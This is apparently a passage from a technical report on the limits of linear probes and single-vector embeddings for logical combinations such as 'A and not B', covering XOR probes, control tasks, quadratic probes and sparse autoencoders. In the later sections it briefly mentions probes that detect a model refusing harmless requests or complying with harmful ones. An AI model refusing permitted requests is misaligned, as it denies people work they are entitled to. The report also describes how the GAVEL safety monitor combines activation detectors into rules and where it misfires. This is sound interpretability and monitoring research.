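| Chair | (1, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Penguin | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Not chair | (−0.8, 0, 0.6) | −0.28 | 0.36 |
| Not penguin | (0, −0.8, 0.6) | 0.36 | −0.28 |

For each image, both correct captions score higher than both incorrect ones. The two negated captions have a cosine of 0.36, compared with 0 for "chair" and "penguin". A query for "chair but not penguin" could use the direction (1, −1, 0), which gives a positive score to the chair image, a negative score to the penguin image and 0 to an image that shows both equally. Negation is therefore geometrically possible, although CLIP's training may not produce this arrangement.

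The test scores also suggest that geometry isn't currently the main obstacle. Kang and colleagues replaced the single inner product with a small network that compares every word with every patch of the image, which raised CLIP's score on NegBench's COCO questions from 41.5 to 48.6 per cent. Alhamoud and colleagues kept single vectors and reached 54.4 per cent, though they used far more training data and examples in the same format as the test.

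### Binding that captions fail to find

CLIP's embeddings contain information about binding (which attribute belongs to which object), but matching images to captions doesn't recover it. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested CLIP on images of two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the colours swapped 50 to 56 per cent of the time on three datasets.

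They then trained linear probes on the image embeddings alone to identify an attribute of a particular object, such as the cube's colour. On CLEVR, a dataset of simple coloured shapes, the probes identified the correct colour out of eight with 96 per cent accuracy, even for combinations of colour and shape missing from the training data. Probes on caption embeddings reached 100 per cent. If swapping the colours left the embedding unchanged, as Kang and colleagues' argument implies, a probe could only guess between the two colours.

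Encoders may learn part of this information even when their training doesn't require it. Koishigarina and colleagues trained control encoders only to recognise which attributes were present, regardless of which object had them. Probes on these encoders still reached 66 per cent for images and 85 per cent for captions. The 100 per cent result for captions is therefore less impressive than it looks, while the image result is well above its control.

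A harder test was to find one red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. Images without the target still contain red objects and spheres, so only the combination of colour and shape identifies the target. Linear probes on CLIP's image embeddings stayed above 80 per cent accuracy with up to 35 objects, while matching images to captions was no better than chance.

Koishigarina and colleagues trained a single matrix on correct and swapped captions, leaving CLIP's encoders unchanged. Multiplying the caption embeddings by this matrix raised accuracy on CLEVR from 58 to 95 per cent. The query is still one vector and the score is still an inner product, but the score now better reflects which attributes belong to which objects in the image. The gain was smaller on real photographs, where accuracy on a test of attributes rose from 63 to 69 per cent.

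They didn't test negation. A similar matrix might help with "no people", but only if the caption encoder gives "people" and "no people" clearly different vectors. Alhamoud and colleagues plotted the two main components of CLIP's caption embeddings and found that affirmative and negated captions overlapped, though they could still differ in other directions.

### Which sets of results can one vector return?

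Even with a perfect encoder, the number of dimensions limits which sets of documents a query can return. We can describe the task as a table with a row for each query and a column for each document. Each cell has a plus sign if the document is relevant to the query and a minus sign if it isn't. The *sign rank* of the table is the smallest number of dimensions in which query and document vectors can have inner products with these signs.

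If a query may ask for any set of k documents, the sign rank is 2k + 1, however many documents there are. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) gives the proof, using a construction from 1985. For k = 2, we can number the documents and give document t the vector (1, t, t², t³, t⁴). To retrieve documents 3 and 7, the query uses the coefficients of the polynomial

−((t − 3)² − ¼)((t − 7)² − ¼),

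which is positive at 3 and 7 and negative at every other whole number. Five dimensions are therefore enough to return any pair from a collection of any size. However, after the vectors are scaled to length 1, the differences between scores become extremely small in a large collection, and any noise would scramble the ranking.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, therefore require a minimum gap of 2γ between the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents, with all vectors of length 1. Queries for different sets must then be at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of such queries fit into d dimensions. If every set of k documents out of n must be retrievable, this gives

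d ≥ ln(number of sets) / ln(1 + 1/γ).

With a gap of 0.2 and a million documents, retrieving any set of 10 takes at least 52 dimensions. No number of dimensions is enough for sets of more than 25, even though the formula gives a minimum of 425 for sets of 100. This is because some set of k documents always has an average vector within about 1/√k of the average of the rest, and a query of length 1 can't separate the two groups by more than the distance between their averages.

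To test real models, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short profiles that list what a person likes. The 1,000 queries are as simple as "Who likes apples?", and each has two correct answers, all drawn from 46 profiles. The queries cover nearly every possible pair of those profiles. Embedding models with up to 4,096 dimensions struggled to place even 20 per cent of the correct profiles in their top 100. With only those 46 profiles to search, the best model still found less than 60 per cent of the correct ones in its top two. BM25, an older method that matches words, was almost perfect, but its score on the 46-profile version fell by more than 89 per cent when the profiles used synonyms.

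The number of dimensions can't explain these failures. Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions are enough for the 46 profiles when the vectors are optimised directly, and they acknowledge that the models must have other weaknesses. Nearly perpendicular vectors would also handle the full dataset. Suppose each attribute has a random vector in 4,096 dimensions and each profile is the sum of about 50 of them. For a single-attribute query, profiles with the attribute score about 1. Profiles without it typically score about 0.11 above or below 0, and the highest such score among the 50,000 profiles is about 0.5.

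We could use the same vectors to find who likes apples but not pears by subtracting the vector for "pears" from the vector for "apples". The typical error rises to 0.16, but nearly all correct profiles still rank above the rest, so a query with one exclusion doesn't require an unusual number of dimensions.

More complicated logical queries can require many dimensions. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) studies queries with m conditions that a document must all satisfy. A document can satisfy each condition by meeting any one of many alternatives, such as having one property or lacking another. The paper uses sign rank to prove that the number of dimensions a single-vector system needs grows exponentially with m, even when no minimum gap between scores is required.

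## How can one tell whether a probe has read the combination?

A probe for "A and not B" can score well without having read the combination. For instance, it may have memorised its training examples, or it may read A and ignore B. A single accuracy figure can't distinguish these cases from a probe that has read the combination, so researchers need additional tests.

### Fitting any labels

With few enough training examples, a linear probe can fit any labels, even labels chosen by tossing a coin. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how few. Suppose that p points lie in N dimensions in *general position*, which means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are 2^p ways to divide them into two classes. The number of divisions that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is

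C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)].

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Each separable division of the first p points gives at least one separable division of p + 1 points. It gives two if a separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through the new point removes one dimension, so this happens for C(p, N − 1) divisions. Therefore C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1), and repeating this step gives the sum above.

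A probe's threshold lets its hyperplane miss the origin, which has the same effect as adding one dimension, so N is d + 1. For four points in a plane, with no three on a line, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, the number of functions of two features that one direction can separate. In three dimensions it gives all 16.

If p is no larger than N, the sum includes every term and the probe can fit all 2^p labelings. If p is 2N, the sum includes exactly half of the terms, so the probe can fit half of the labelings. The change is abrupt in a large space. For 5,120 dimensions, the shares are:

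| Training examples | Share of labelings a probe can fit |
|---|---|
| 5,121 or fewer | 100% |
| 10,000 | 99.2% |
| 10,242 | 50% |
| 10,500 | 0.6% |
| 11,000 | less than 1 in a trillion |

Marks trained his XOR probes on 2,400 statements, far below the limit for activations of this size. If the activations were in general position, the probes could have fitted any labels, so only their held-out accuracy counts as evidence. The held-out set of 600 statements is large enough to rule out luck. If the statements were independent, a probe with a true accuracy of 75 per cent would score between about 71 and 79 per cent in 95 per cent of such tests.

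A probe needs a held-out test even when it has a lot of training data. With 11,000 examples, a probe can't fit random labels perfectly, but it can still get far more than half of them right.

The way researchers split the data can also bias the held-out score, as Marks suspected for his shuffled model. Suppose a dataset contains ten statements about India, five true and five false, and a random split puts two of them in the test set. If both are true, the training set has three true statements and five false ones, so a probe that has learned to answer "false" for India gets both test statements wrong. If both are false, a probe that has learned to answer "true" also gets both wrong. If one is true and the other false, the probe gets one right. Its average accuracy over all possible splits is 28 per cent, although the word "India" carries no information about truth in the full dataset.

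To avoid this, researchers can put all the statements about India in either the training set or the test set. "India" then doesn't predict whether a training statement is true, because five of the ten statements are true. Researchers can also draw the training and test statements independently, with replacement, but some statements will then appear in both sets.

### Reading A and ignoring B

A probe can pass a fair held-out test by reading only one of the two features. Suppose 200 of 1,000 texts have A, 100 have B, and 20 have both. The table compares a perfect probe for A alone with a probe that reads "A and not B" and is right 95 per cent of the time in each case.

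| Case | Texts | Correct, probe for A | Correct, probe for "A and not B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 720 | 720 | 684 |
| A only | 180 | 180 | 171 |
| B only | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Both | 20 | 0 | 19 |
| Total | 1,000 | 980 | 950 |

The probe for A scores higher, at 98 per cent to 95, although it never excludes a text because of B. Other common summary scores also fail to reveal this. The average of its accuracies on positive and negative texts is 98.8 per cent, and its AUROC is 0.99. The failure is visible only in the row for "both", where its accuracy is zero. Researchers should therefore report accuracy for each of the four cases.

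Someone who only wants few errors on texts like these might reasonably choose the probe for A, because 90 per cent of its selections are correct, compared with 81 per cent for the other probe. But if half of the texts with A also had B, half of its selections would be wrong. A reader can use the four separate accuracies to work out how a probe would perform on any such mix of texts.

The test set needs enough examples of the rarest case, texts with both features. If the test set is a fifth of these 1,000 texts, it contains about four. Even if the probe gets all four right, its true error rate on such texts could be as high as 53 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 100 such texts and no errors, the upper limit is 3 per cent.

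Rare cases also affect training. Ignoring B adds only 20 errors in 1,000, so a penalty on large weights can outweigh the benefit of excluding B, especially if A and B have similar vectors and excluding B requires large weights. Training on equal numbers of all four cases makes the probe less likely to ignore B.

### Training on some conditions and testing on others

Even four good accuracies can mislead if the test texts come from the same source as the training texts. If most of the "cat but not happy" texts come from a veterinary website, a probe that only detects medical vocabulary will do well. Researchers can detect such a shortcut by testing the probe on a kind of text that wasn't in its training data.

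Neuroscientists have developed this kind of test in detail. They measure *cross-condition generalisation*, the accuracy of a linear decoder on conditions left out of its training. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* gives the example of a decoder that learns to tell triangles from circles using only red shapes and is then tested on blue ones.

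*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) combines this measure with *shattering dimensionality*, the average accuracy of linear decoders over all ways of dividing the conditions into two equal groups. Two monkeys learned whether to release a button or keep holding it after seeing one of four images. After 50 to 70 trials, the context switched without warning, and the correct action for every image reversed. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to divide these into two groups of four. Three of these divisions correspond to the context, the reward and the correct action.

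If context, reward and action each had their own direction and their effects simply added up, the eight conditions would form the corners of a box. Decoders for all three variables would generalise perfectly, but a linear decoder could separate only 7 of the 35 divisions. These are the three variables and four majority votes among them, such as "at least two of A, B and not C are true". If the eight conditions instead lay at random positions in a high-dimensional space, a linear decoder could separate all 35 divisions, but a decoder for context trained only on the rewarded conditions would perform at chance on the unrewarded ones.

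The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas (the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex). Just before an image appeared, decoders for the context and the previous trial's reward generalised across conditions in all three areas. Decoders for the previous action generalised only in the two prefrontal areas, although ordinary decoders could also read that action from the hippocampus.

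After the image appeared, nearly all 35 divisions were readable, and shattering dimensionality rose from 0.70–0.75 to 0.88–0.89. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, ordinary decoders identified the context with about 90 per cent accuracy, but cross-condition generalisation was at chance, a failure that a standard held-out test would not have detected.

Bernardi and colleagues also found that cross-condition generalisation for context was significantly lower, by 0.07 to 0.11, on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, while ordinary decoding accuracy did not change significantly. This suggests that the arrangement matters for behaviour, but the contrast between the two measures is weak, because ordinary accuracy fell nearly as much, by 0.05 to 0.07, and its estimates were noisier.

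The contrast was much clearer in an artificial network. The researchers trained a small network to classify images of the digits 1 to 8 by whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was above 4. Linear decoders could read all 35 divisions of the digits, including arbitrary ones, almost perfectly from the network's last hidden layer. Only the decoders for the two divisions in the network's task generalised to digits they had not been trained on.

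Cover's theorem explains why the arbitrary divisions were readable. The layer had 100 units, and the images of each digit formed a fairly tight cluster. Eight clusters in 100 dimensions are few enough for a linear decoder to fit any labeling of them. New images of the same digits fall into the same clusters, so the decoder can pass an ordinary held-out test even when the labels are arbitrary. The number of distinct conditions in the data therefore matters as well as the number of examples.

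### The trade-off between combinations and transfer

As the debate over Marks's XORs showed, the product terms that make every combination readable can also make a probe for A fail on texts with B. The table compares the two probes' error rates in the same cube, where the vectors for A and B have length 1, the XOR vector has length s, and noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction.

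| Length of the XOR vector, s | Probe for XOR | Probe for A, trained without B and tested with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | under 0.01% |
| 0.25 | 11% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.04% |
| 0.8 | under 0.01% | 8% |
| 1 | under 0.01% | 50% |

At s = 0.5, both probes work well. Bernardi and colleagues describe the same compromise as a distorted square, and they found it in simulations across a wide range of distortions. The compromise depends on low noise, since doubling the noise raises the error rates at s = 0.5 to 11 and 4.7 per cent.

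A probe for A can be trained without examples of B, but a probe for "A and not B" needs training examples of all four combinations of A and B being present or absent. A transfer test for the combination must therefore vary something other than A and B. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes such a test. Monkeys learned a task with two sets of coloured stimuli, and the researchers tested whether neurons encoded context, shape and their XOR the same way in both sets. Early in learning, neurons' responses to context in one set were not significantly correlated with their responses to context in the other (−0.15). After learning, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained on context in one set worked on the other.

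For a language model, researchers could train a probe for "about a cat but not happy" on film reviews covering all four combinations of the two features, then test it on letters covering the same four. If it fails only on letters that are both happy and about a cat, it hasn't learned to exclude happiness in general. If it fails in all four cases, the threshold may need adjusting, as with the truth probes that misclassified many statements about cities.

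### Control tasks with random labels

Researchers can also measure how much a probe memorises by training it on labels that have nothing to do with the concept. Hewitt and Liang did this for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

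They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model. All figures are percentages, except for selectivity, which is in percentage points.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The nonlinear probe with 1,000 units gained only 0.1 points on the real task but memorised far more of the random tags. The linear probe also learned most of them, so linearity alone doesn't prevent memorisation.

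In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that probes need not be simple. In their view, probing should estimate *mutual information*, which is how much an activation reduces uncertainty about a property. Every probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. For their control, they used a version of the activation that identified only the word and not its context, rather than random labels. For parts of speech, full activations from the model BERT gave a higher estimate than this control in only five of eleven languages.

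Mutual information doesn't show whether a linear probe can read a combination. If an activation determines A and B, it also determines their XOR, whether or not a hyperplane separates the cases where the XOR is true from those where it is false. Pimentel and colleagues point out that researchers need a formal definition of how easy the information is to extract. Linear separability is one such definition. Because this report asks what a linear probe can read, restricting the probe to one direction isn't a flaw in the method.

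Another objection is that accuracy on random labels depends partly on the model, whereas selectivity attributes it to the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy was substantially lower for a model with random weights than for a trained one, with all three probing methods. A trained model makes words easier to recognise, which makes their random labels easier to memorise. Low selectivity can therefore reflect a good representation of words. Hewitt and Liang had noticed a related problem in ELMo, where the first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4 points).

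Control tasks are still used, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property. But high selectivity isn't enough to show that a probe has read a combination. In the example with 1,000 texts, the probe for A could have high selectivity because it reads a real feature and memorises nothing, but that feature isn't "A and not B".

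Control tasks are most useful when the same items have to appear in training and testing, as common words do. If the test uses only new cities, memorising labels for the old ones doesn't help the probe, so the split already controls for memorisation.

For a combination, a more informative control is to train probes on arbitrary groups of conditions. With a third feature C, there are eight conditions, and "A and not B" selects two of them. Of the 28 possible pairs, 12 are conjunctions of two features or their absences, which a probe can read even if the features' effects only add up. A probe can read the other 16 only if the activations also contain product terms. If probes read those 16 just as well, almost any grouping of these conditions is readable, and success on "A and not B" is no evidence that the network treats it as a concept.

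### Finding out what the network uses

None of these tests shows whether the network uses the combination. Testing that requires an intervention. Adding the probe's direction, u_A − u_B, isn't a good test because it strengthens A as well as weakening B, so the change in A alone could cause any change in the output.

Changing one concept separately can test whether a model has combined it with another. Suppose a model recommends a film only if the review is enthusiastic and doesn't mention violence. Adding the vector for "violence" to the activation of an enthusiastic, non-violent review should stop the recommendation, while adding it to the activation of an unenthusiastic review should make no difference. If the model's score for "recommend" falls equally for both reviews, the model is adding separate effects of enthusiasm and violence, and only a later threshold combines them. Adding random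 vectors of the same length shows how much of the change comes from simply disturbing the activation.

Researchers can also trace where a probe's reading comes from. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) used *transcoders*, which approximate the nonlinear part of each layer with features that are rarely active and often interpretable. Once transcoders replace the original computation, researchers can follow each feature's contribution along the remaining linear paths. The paper traced these contributions to the reading w·h of a linear probe, rather than to the model's score for its next word as earlier work had done. It did this for probes of toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness.

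In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, removing features that contributed to the probe's reading but not to the next word lowered the average toxicity reading from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing features that contributed only to the next word changed that word every time and lowered the reading by 0.7. The model can therefore represent that a text is toxic without using this information to choose the next word, although it might use it later in the text.

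The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe's own features lowered the reading from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next word in 25 per cent of cases. Removing the features it shared with the next word lowered the reading to 2.9. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, removing the truthfulness probe's own features had almost no effect on its reading.

Tracing can reveal shortcuts that accuracy doesn't show. One feature behind the truthfulness probe responded to place names, and the dataset contained many false statements about geography. Another feature appeared in 71 of the reasoning prompts and in none of the prompts that only required recall. It responded to questions offering two options, such as "formal or casual", so it may have detected the format of the question instead of the reasoning.

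Finding a feature by tracing doesn't prove that the probe relies on a shortcut. The most informative feature for the sentiment probe appeared in 87 of 100 cases and was about equally active in positive and negative reviews. Palit and colleagues conclude that it detects the kind of text. But a feature that is equally active in both classes shifts all the readings by the same amount, so it can't separate the classes. Tracing also misses any feature that the transcoder merges with others or leaves out.

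Palit and colleagues didn't trace probes for logical combinations, but their method suggests a way to check them. When a text contains both A and B, B's features should lower the reading of a probe for "A and not B", or the reading should lack the positive contribution of a feature that is active only when A occurs without B. If neither happens, the probe isn't excluding B. Removing B's features from the activations for these texts should also raise the reading above the threshold.

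### A protocol for "A and not B"

For a probe meant to read "about a cat but not happy", these checks could take the following form.

1. Collect equal numbers of texts for all four cases from at least two sources, such as reviews and letters, with 100 or more test texts per case and source. Keep texts about the same subject on the same side of the split.
2. Train the probe on one source. Choose its layer and threshold using a separate part of that source, not the test texts.
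3. Report the accuracy for each case, next to that of a probe for "about a cat" trained on the same texts. The texts that are both happy and about a cat are the crucial comparison.
4. Test the probe on the other source without retraining it, and report all four accuracies again.
5. Train the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights and on arbitrary groups of conditions. If these probes do equally well, the result says little about what the network has learned.
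6. Remove the "happy" features from texts that have both properties, and check that the probe's reading rises above the threshold. Then add the "happy" vector to texts about cats and to other texts, and compare the changes in the model's output.

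## What can replace a single linear probe when it fails?

If a probe for "A and not B" fails these tests, the simplest replacement is a pair of linear probes, one for A and one for B. Each has its own threshold, and a logical rule combines their yes-or-no outputs. The pair can express any function of A and B, including XOR, as long as each feature is linearly readable on its own. Changing the rule doesn't require retraining.

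### Two probes joined by a rule

Suppose A and B have perpendicular unit vectors, and noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction. Each probe is then wrong 0.6 per cent of the time. Combining the two probes to detect "A and not B" misses 1.2 per cent of texts with only A, because both probes must be right. It wrongly accepts 0.6 per cent of texts with both features, because the probe for B fails on them. A single linear probe for "A and not B" makes each of these errors 3.9 per cent of the time.

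The comparison changes when the two features have similar vectors. A probe for A must not respond to B, so it can use only the part of A's vector perpendicular to B's. When the cosine between the vectors is 0.8, this part has a length of 0.6, and each probe's error rises to 6.7 per cent. The table gives the highest error rate among the four cases.

| Combination | Cosine between A and B | One direction | Two probes and a rule |
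|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.9% | 13% |
| A and not B | 0 | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| A and not B | 0.8 | 21% | 10% |
| XOR | 0 | at least 50% | 1.2% |
| XOR | 0.8 | at least 50% | 13% |

For "A and B", a single direction can use the part that the two vectors share, which the separate probes discard. At this noise level, the single direction performs better once the cosine between the vectors exceeds about 0.35. For "A and not B", the rule still performs better because it uses one boundary to exclude texts with neither feature and another to exclude texts with both, while a single direction has to exclude both groups with one boundary.

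These figures assume that each probe works whether or not the other feature is present. A probe for A that was trained without texts containing B may fail on such texts, and no rule can correct that. Because the rule does the combining, reading XOR with two probes and a rule shows that A and B are readable, but not that the network has combined them.

In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) built a safety monitor that detects 23 "cognitive elements" in a model's activations, such as making a threat or discussing taxation, and combines them using nine rules. The rule for tax scams is "threaten and taxation". The phishing rule requires the model to be creating content and also either telling someone to click on something, telling them to provide something, or dealing with personal information.

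They tested the monitor on Mistral-7B with synthetic conversations, including harmless ones on closely related subjects. For comparison, they trained a classifier to recognise each category of misuse directly. On average, the rules raised balanced accuracy from the direct classifier's 0.92 to 0.96 and reduced false positives from 7 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The largest improvement was for phishing, where false positives fell from 35 per cent to zero. For SQL injection, an attack on databases, the direct classifier had higher balanced accuracy, at 0.97 against 0.94. The rules also falsely flagged 8.8 per cent of ordinary conversations from one public dataset and 0.8 per cent from another.

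The detectors are outputs of a small recurrent network, not linear probes, so these results support combining narrow detectors but don't show how well linear ones would perform. The monitor added less than 1 per cent to the model's running time.

Rozenfeld and colleagues usually applied each rule to the whole conversation, so a threat in one message and a mention of tax in another can trigger it together, even if the two are unrelated. A probe on one activation can't combine evidence across messages unless the model has already brought it together in that activation. Exclusions are harder, because a rule for "A and not B" can stop a conversation before B appears. The rule language allows "not", but none of the nine rules uses it.

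### Adding a product to the probe

A *quadratic probe* adds products of activation entries to a linear probe's weighted sum. A single extra term, (w_A·h)(w_B·h), makes XOR readable because it multiplies the readings for A and B, giving the product AB that a linear probe lacks.

Multiplying the two readings also tolerates larger errors than adding them. Suppose each reading is within ε of its true value, 0 or 1. The product is at least (1 − ε)² when both features are present and at most ε(1 + ε) otherwise, so a threshold can separate the cases if ε is below 1/3. Adding the readings requires ε below 1/4. Applying a separate threshold to each reading works for any ε below 1/2, which is a reason to use this method when the two features are close to binary.

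The cost depends on how many products the probe includes. For an activation with 4,096 entries, the numbers of parameters are:

| Probe | Parameters |
|---|---|
| One direction and threshold | 4,097 |
| Two directions, each with a threshold | 8,194 |
| One direction plus one product of two readings | 12,289 |
| One direction plus 64 weighted squares | 266,305 |
| Full quadratic, with every pair of entries | 8,394,753 |

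The fourth row is a *low-rank* probe, which squares the readings along 64 directions and gives each square a weight. It can express the product of two readings using two squares, because xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)². The full quadratic probe could fit arbitrary labels on more than eight million examples in general position, so it needs control tasks even more than a linear probe does.

Lee and Kondor give a theoretical reason for choosing polynomials over other nonlinear probes. Under mild conditions, if two models with linear output layers give the same output scores for every input, their final activations differ only by an *affine* change (a linear map plus a shift). A family of probes meant to describe what a model represents should therefore contain the same functions after any such change. They prove that, among families built as weighted sums of a finite set of functions, only the polynomials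 up to some fixed degree meet this requirement. Linear probes are degree 1 and full quadratic probes are degree 2. The argument is exact only for the final layer, but researchers often probe the middle ones.

In a synthetic test, a linear probe scored 0.501 on the negation of XOR in 64 dimensions, while a full quadratic classifier, which includes every pairwise product of its inputs, scored 1.000. On real data for subject–verb agreement, a classifier that used only a single product of two weighted sums of probe scores reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. A full quadratic on the same scores reached only 0.82 to 0.87, although it fitted its training data almost perfectly. Classifiers trained directly on the raw activations of both words did worse still, 20 to 32 points behind the single product. It therefore helped to read simple features with linear probes before multiplying the results.

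They also tested whether probes could detect when a model either complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, which is the XOR of "the request is risky" and "the model refuses". A linear combination of the two probe scores had an AUROC of 0.906, and adding their product raised it to 0.976. If the scores were exactly binary and the four cases equally common, any linear combination would have an AUROC of 0.5. The high linear score suggests that the cases were far from equally common, which would leave less room for the product to improve the result.

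In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested polynomials up to degree 5 as detectors of harmful prompts. They started from an ordinary linear probe and added one degree at a time, each with 64 directions, keeping the earlier terms fixed. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags.

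| Model | Linear probe | Degree-5 polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.48 |

The average gain is less than one point, although accuracy on some categories of harmful prompt rose by up to 10 per cent. Both kinds of probe scored about 10 to 13 points lower on the test set than on validation data taken from the training set. This drop is far larger than the gain from the extra terms, so the change of data seems to be the main difficulty, rather than the shape of the boundary. The task also involves a single broad concept, so the result is weak evidence about combinations that require a product.

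Oldfield and colleagues used the polynomial probe's higher-degree terms only for prompts on which the linear probe was unsure. This often matched the full polynomial's performance with slightly more compute than the linear probe. They trained on tens of thousands of prompts and expect that smaller datasets may need stronger safeguards against overfitting.

### A feature that no direction reads

A linear probe sometimes fails on a single concept rather than a combination, and a nonlinear probe may still read it. A 2026 puzzle from BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, contains a small text classifier that recognises eight features, including "food" and "country". Linear probes on a hidden layer with 64 neurons read seven of them with an AUROC of at least 0.995. For "country", the linear probe scored 0.487, no better than guessing, while a small nonlinear probe scored 0.987.

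"Country" wasn't a hidden combination of the other features. One solver compared it with the AND, OR and XOR of every pair of them, and the best match was 51 per cent. A quadratic probe on the eight main components of the activations then reached 0.973. Its most important direction turned out to lie close to the probe vector for "food", with a cosine of 0.87. The network used one axis for both features. The sign of the reading shows whether a text mentions food, and its distance from zero shows whether it mentions a country. These idealised readings follow the same pattern:

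| Text mentions | Reading on the food axis | Square of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Food only | 2 | 4 |
| Food and a country | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A country only | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Neither | −2 | 4 |

Mentioning a country lowers the reading by 1.5 in texts about food and raises it by 1.5 in other texts. The average effect is zero, so "country" has no representation vector for a linear probe to find. The square of the reading separates texts that mention a country from texts that don't, and in the actual network it had an AUROC of 0.976.

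In the idealised version, a threshold of 1 on the food axis separates "food but no country" from everything else. One direction can therefore read this exclusion, even though it can't read "country". Two probes joined by a rule could read "country" by checking that the value on this axis is between −1 and 1, but a researcher would be unlikely to train them without already knowing how the features are arranged.

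The classifier shows that a failed linear probe is weak evidence that a feature is absent. It is tiny and comes from a puzzle, so it doesn't show how often language models store features this way. The solver also trained a version of the network to recognise "country" while hiding it from a linear classifier. On that version, linear probes had an AUROC of 0.52 and nonlinear probes 0.97.

### Sparse autoencoders

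A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network trained without labels to find readable directions. It rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large dictionary of vectors. Its encoder has one unit per dictionary entry. In the standard design, each unit takes the inner product of the activation with its own direction, adds a constant and applies a ReLU. The decoder multiplies each unit's output by that unit's dictionary vector and adds up the results. Training penalises error in the rebuilt activation as well as the number or strength of active units.

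A unit that is active exactly when an inner product exceeds a threshold can't separate anything that a linear probe couldn't. A probe that adds up several of these units can separate more. For example, if one unit detects "A and not B" and another detects "B and not A", their sum detects A XOR B.

Autoencoders produce units for "A and not B", but often for a reason that has little to do with the language model. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied units in autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B that seemed to detect a word's first letter. One was active on most words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but inactive on "short". A unit for variants of "short" was active instead, and its dictionary vector contained a component of the "starts with S" direction. Switching this second unit off removed much of the model's preference for the right first letter,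 but had no significant effect when the researchers first removed that component from the vector.

They called this *feature absorption* and traced it to the penalty on active units. The word "short" always starts with S, so separate units for the two features would both have to be active on it. The penalty is lower if the "short" unit carries both vectors and the other unit stays inactive. That other unit then represents "starts with S and is not 'short'". In a toy model, they made one feature active on 25 per cent of inputs and a second on 5 per cent, always together with the first. Absorption reduces the average number of active units for this pair from 0.30 to 0.25 without losing accuracy, and the trained autoencoder learned this solution.

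Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on a language model, and none of the first-letter units matched a linear probe. Their measure of absorption required switching units off and stopped working after layer 17. According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), a later measure is more consistent across layers because it calculates how much each unit contributes to a linear probe's reading.

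*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still lists absorption among the limits of current autoencoders, along with composite units, which merge features that often occur together. The sparsity penalty can therefore produce units for "A and B" as well as "A and not B", so finding such a unit doesn't show that the language model treats the combination as a concept.

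*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calculates when a related kind of merging lowers an autoencoder's training loss. It uses the term absorption for cases where a family of concepts, such as kinds of fruit, collapses into one shared direction. Suppose k members of the family are active, each with a distinguishing part of length α that is perpendicular to the others. Using k units adds kλ to the loss, where λ is the penalty per active unit. Using one shared unit adds λ plus an error of kα². The shared unit therefore gives a lower loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). On synthetic data, this formula predicted the switch to within 15 per cent in all 30 settings tested. This kind of absorption loses the distinction between members of the family, such as apple and pear, whereas in the first-letter case the general unit fails to activate on some of the words it should cover.

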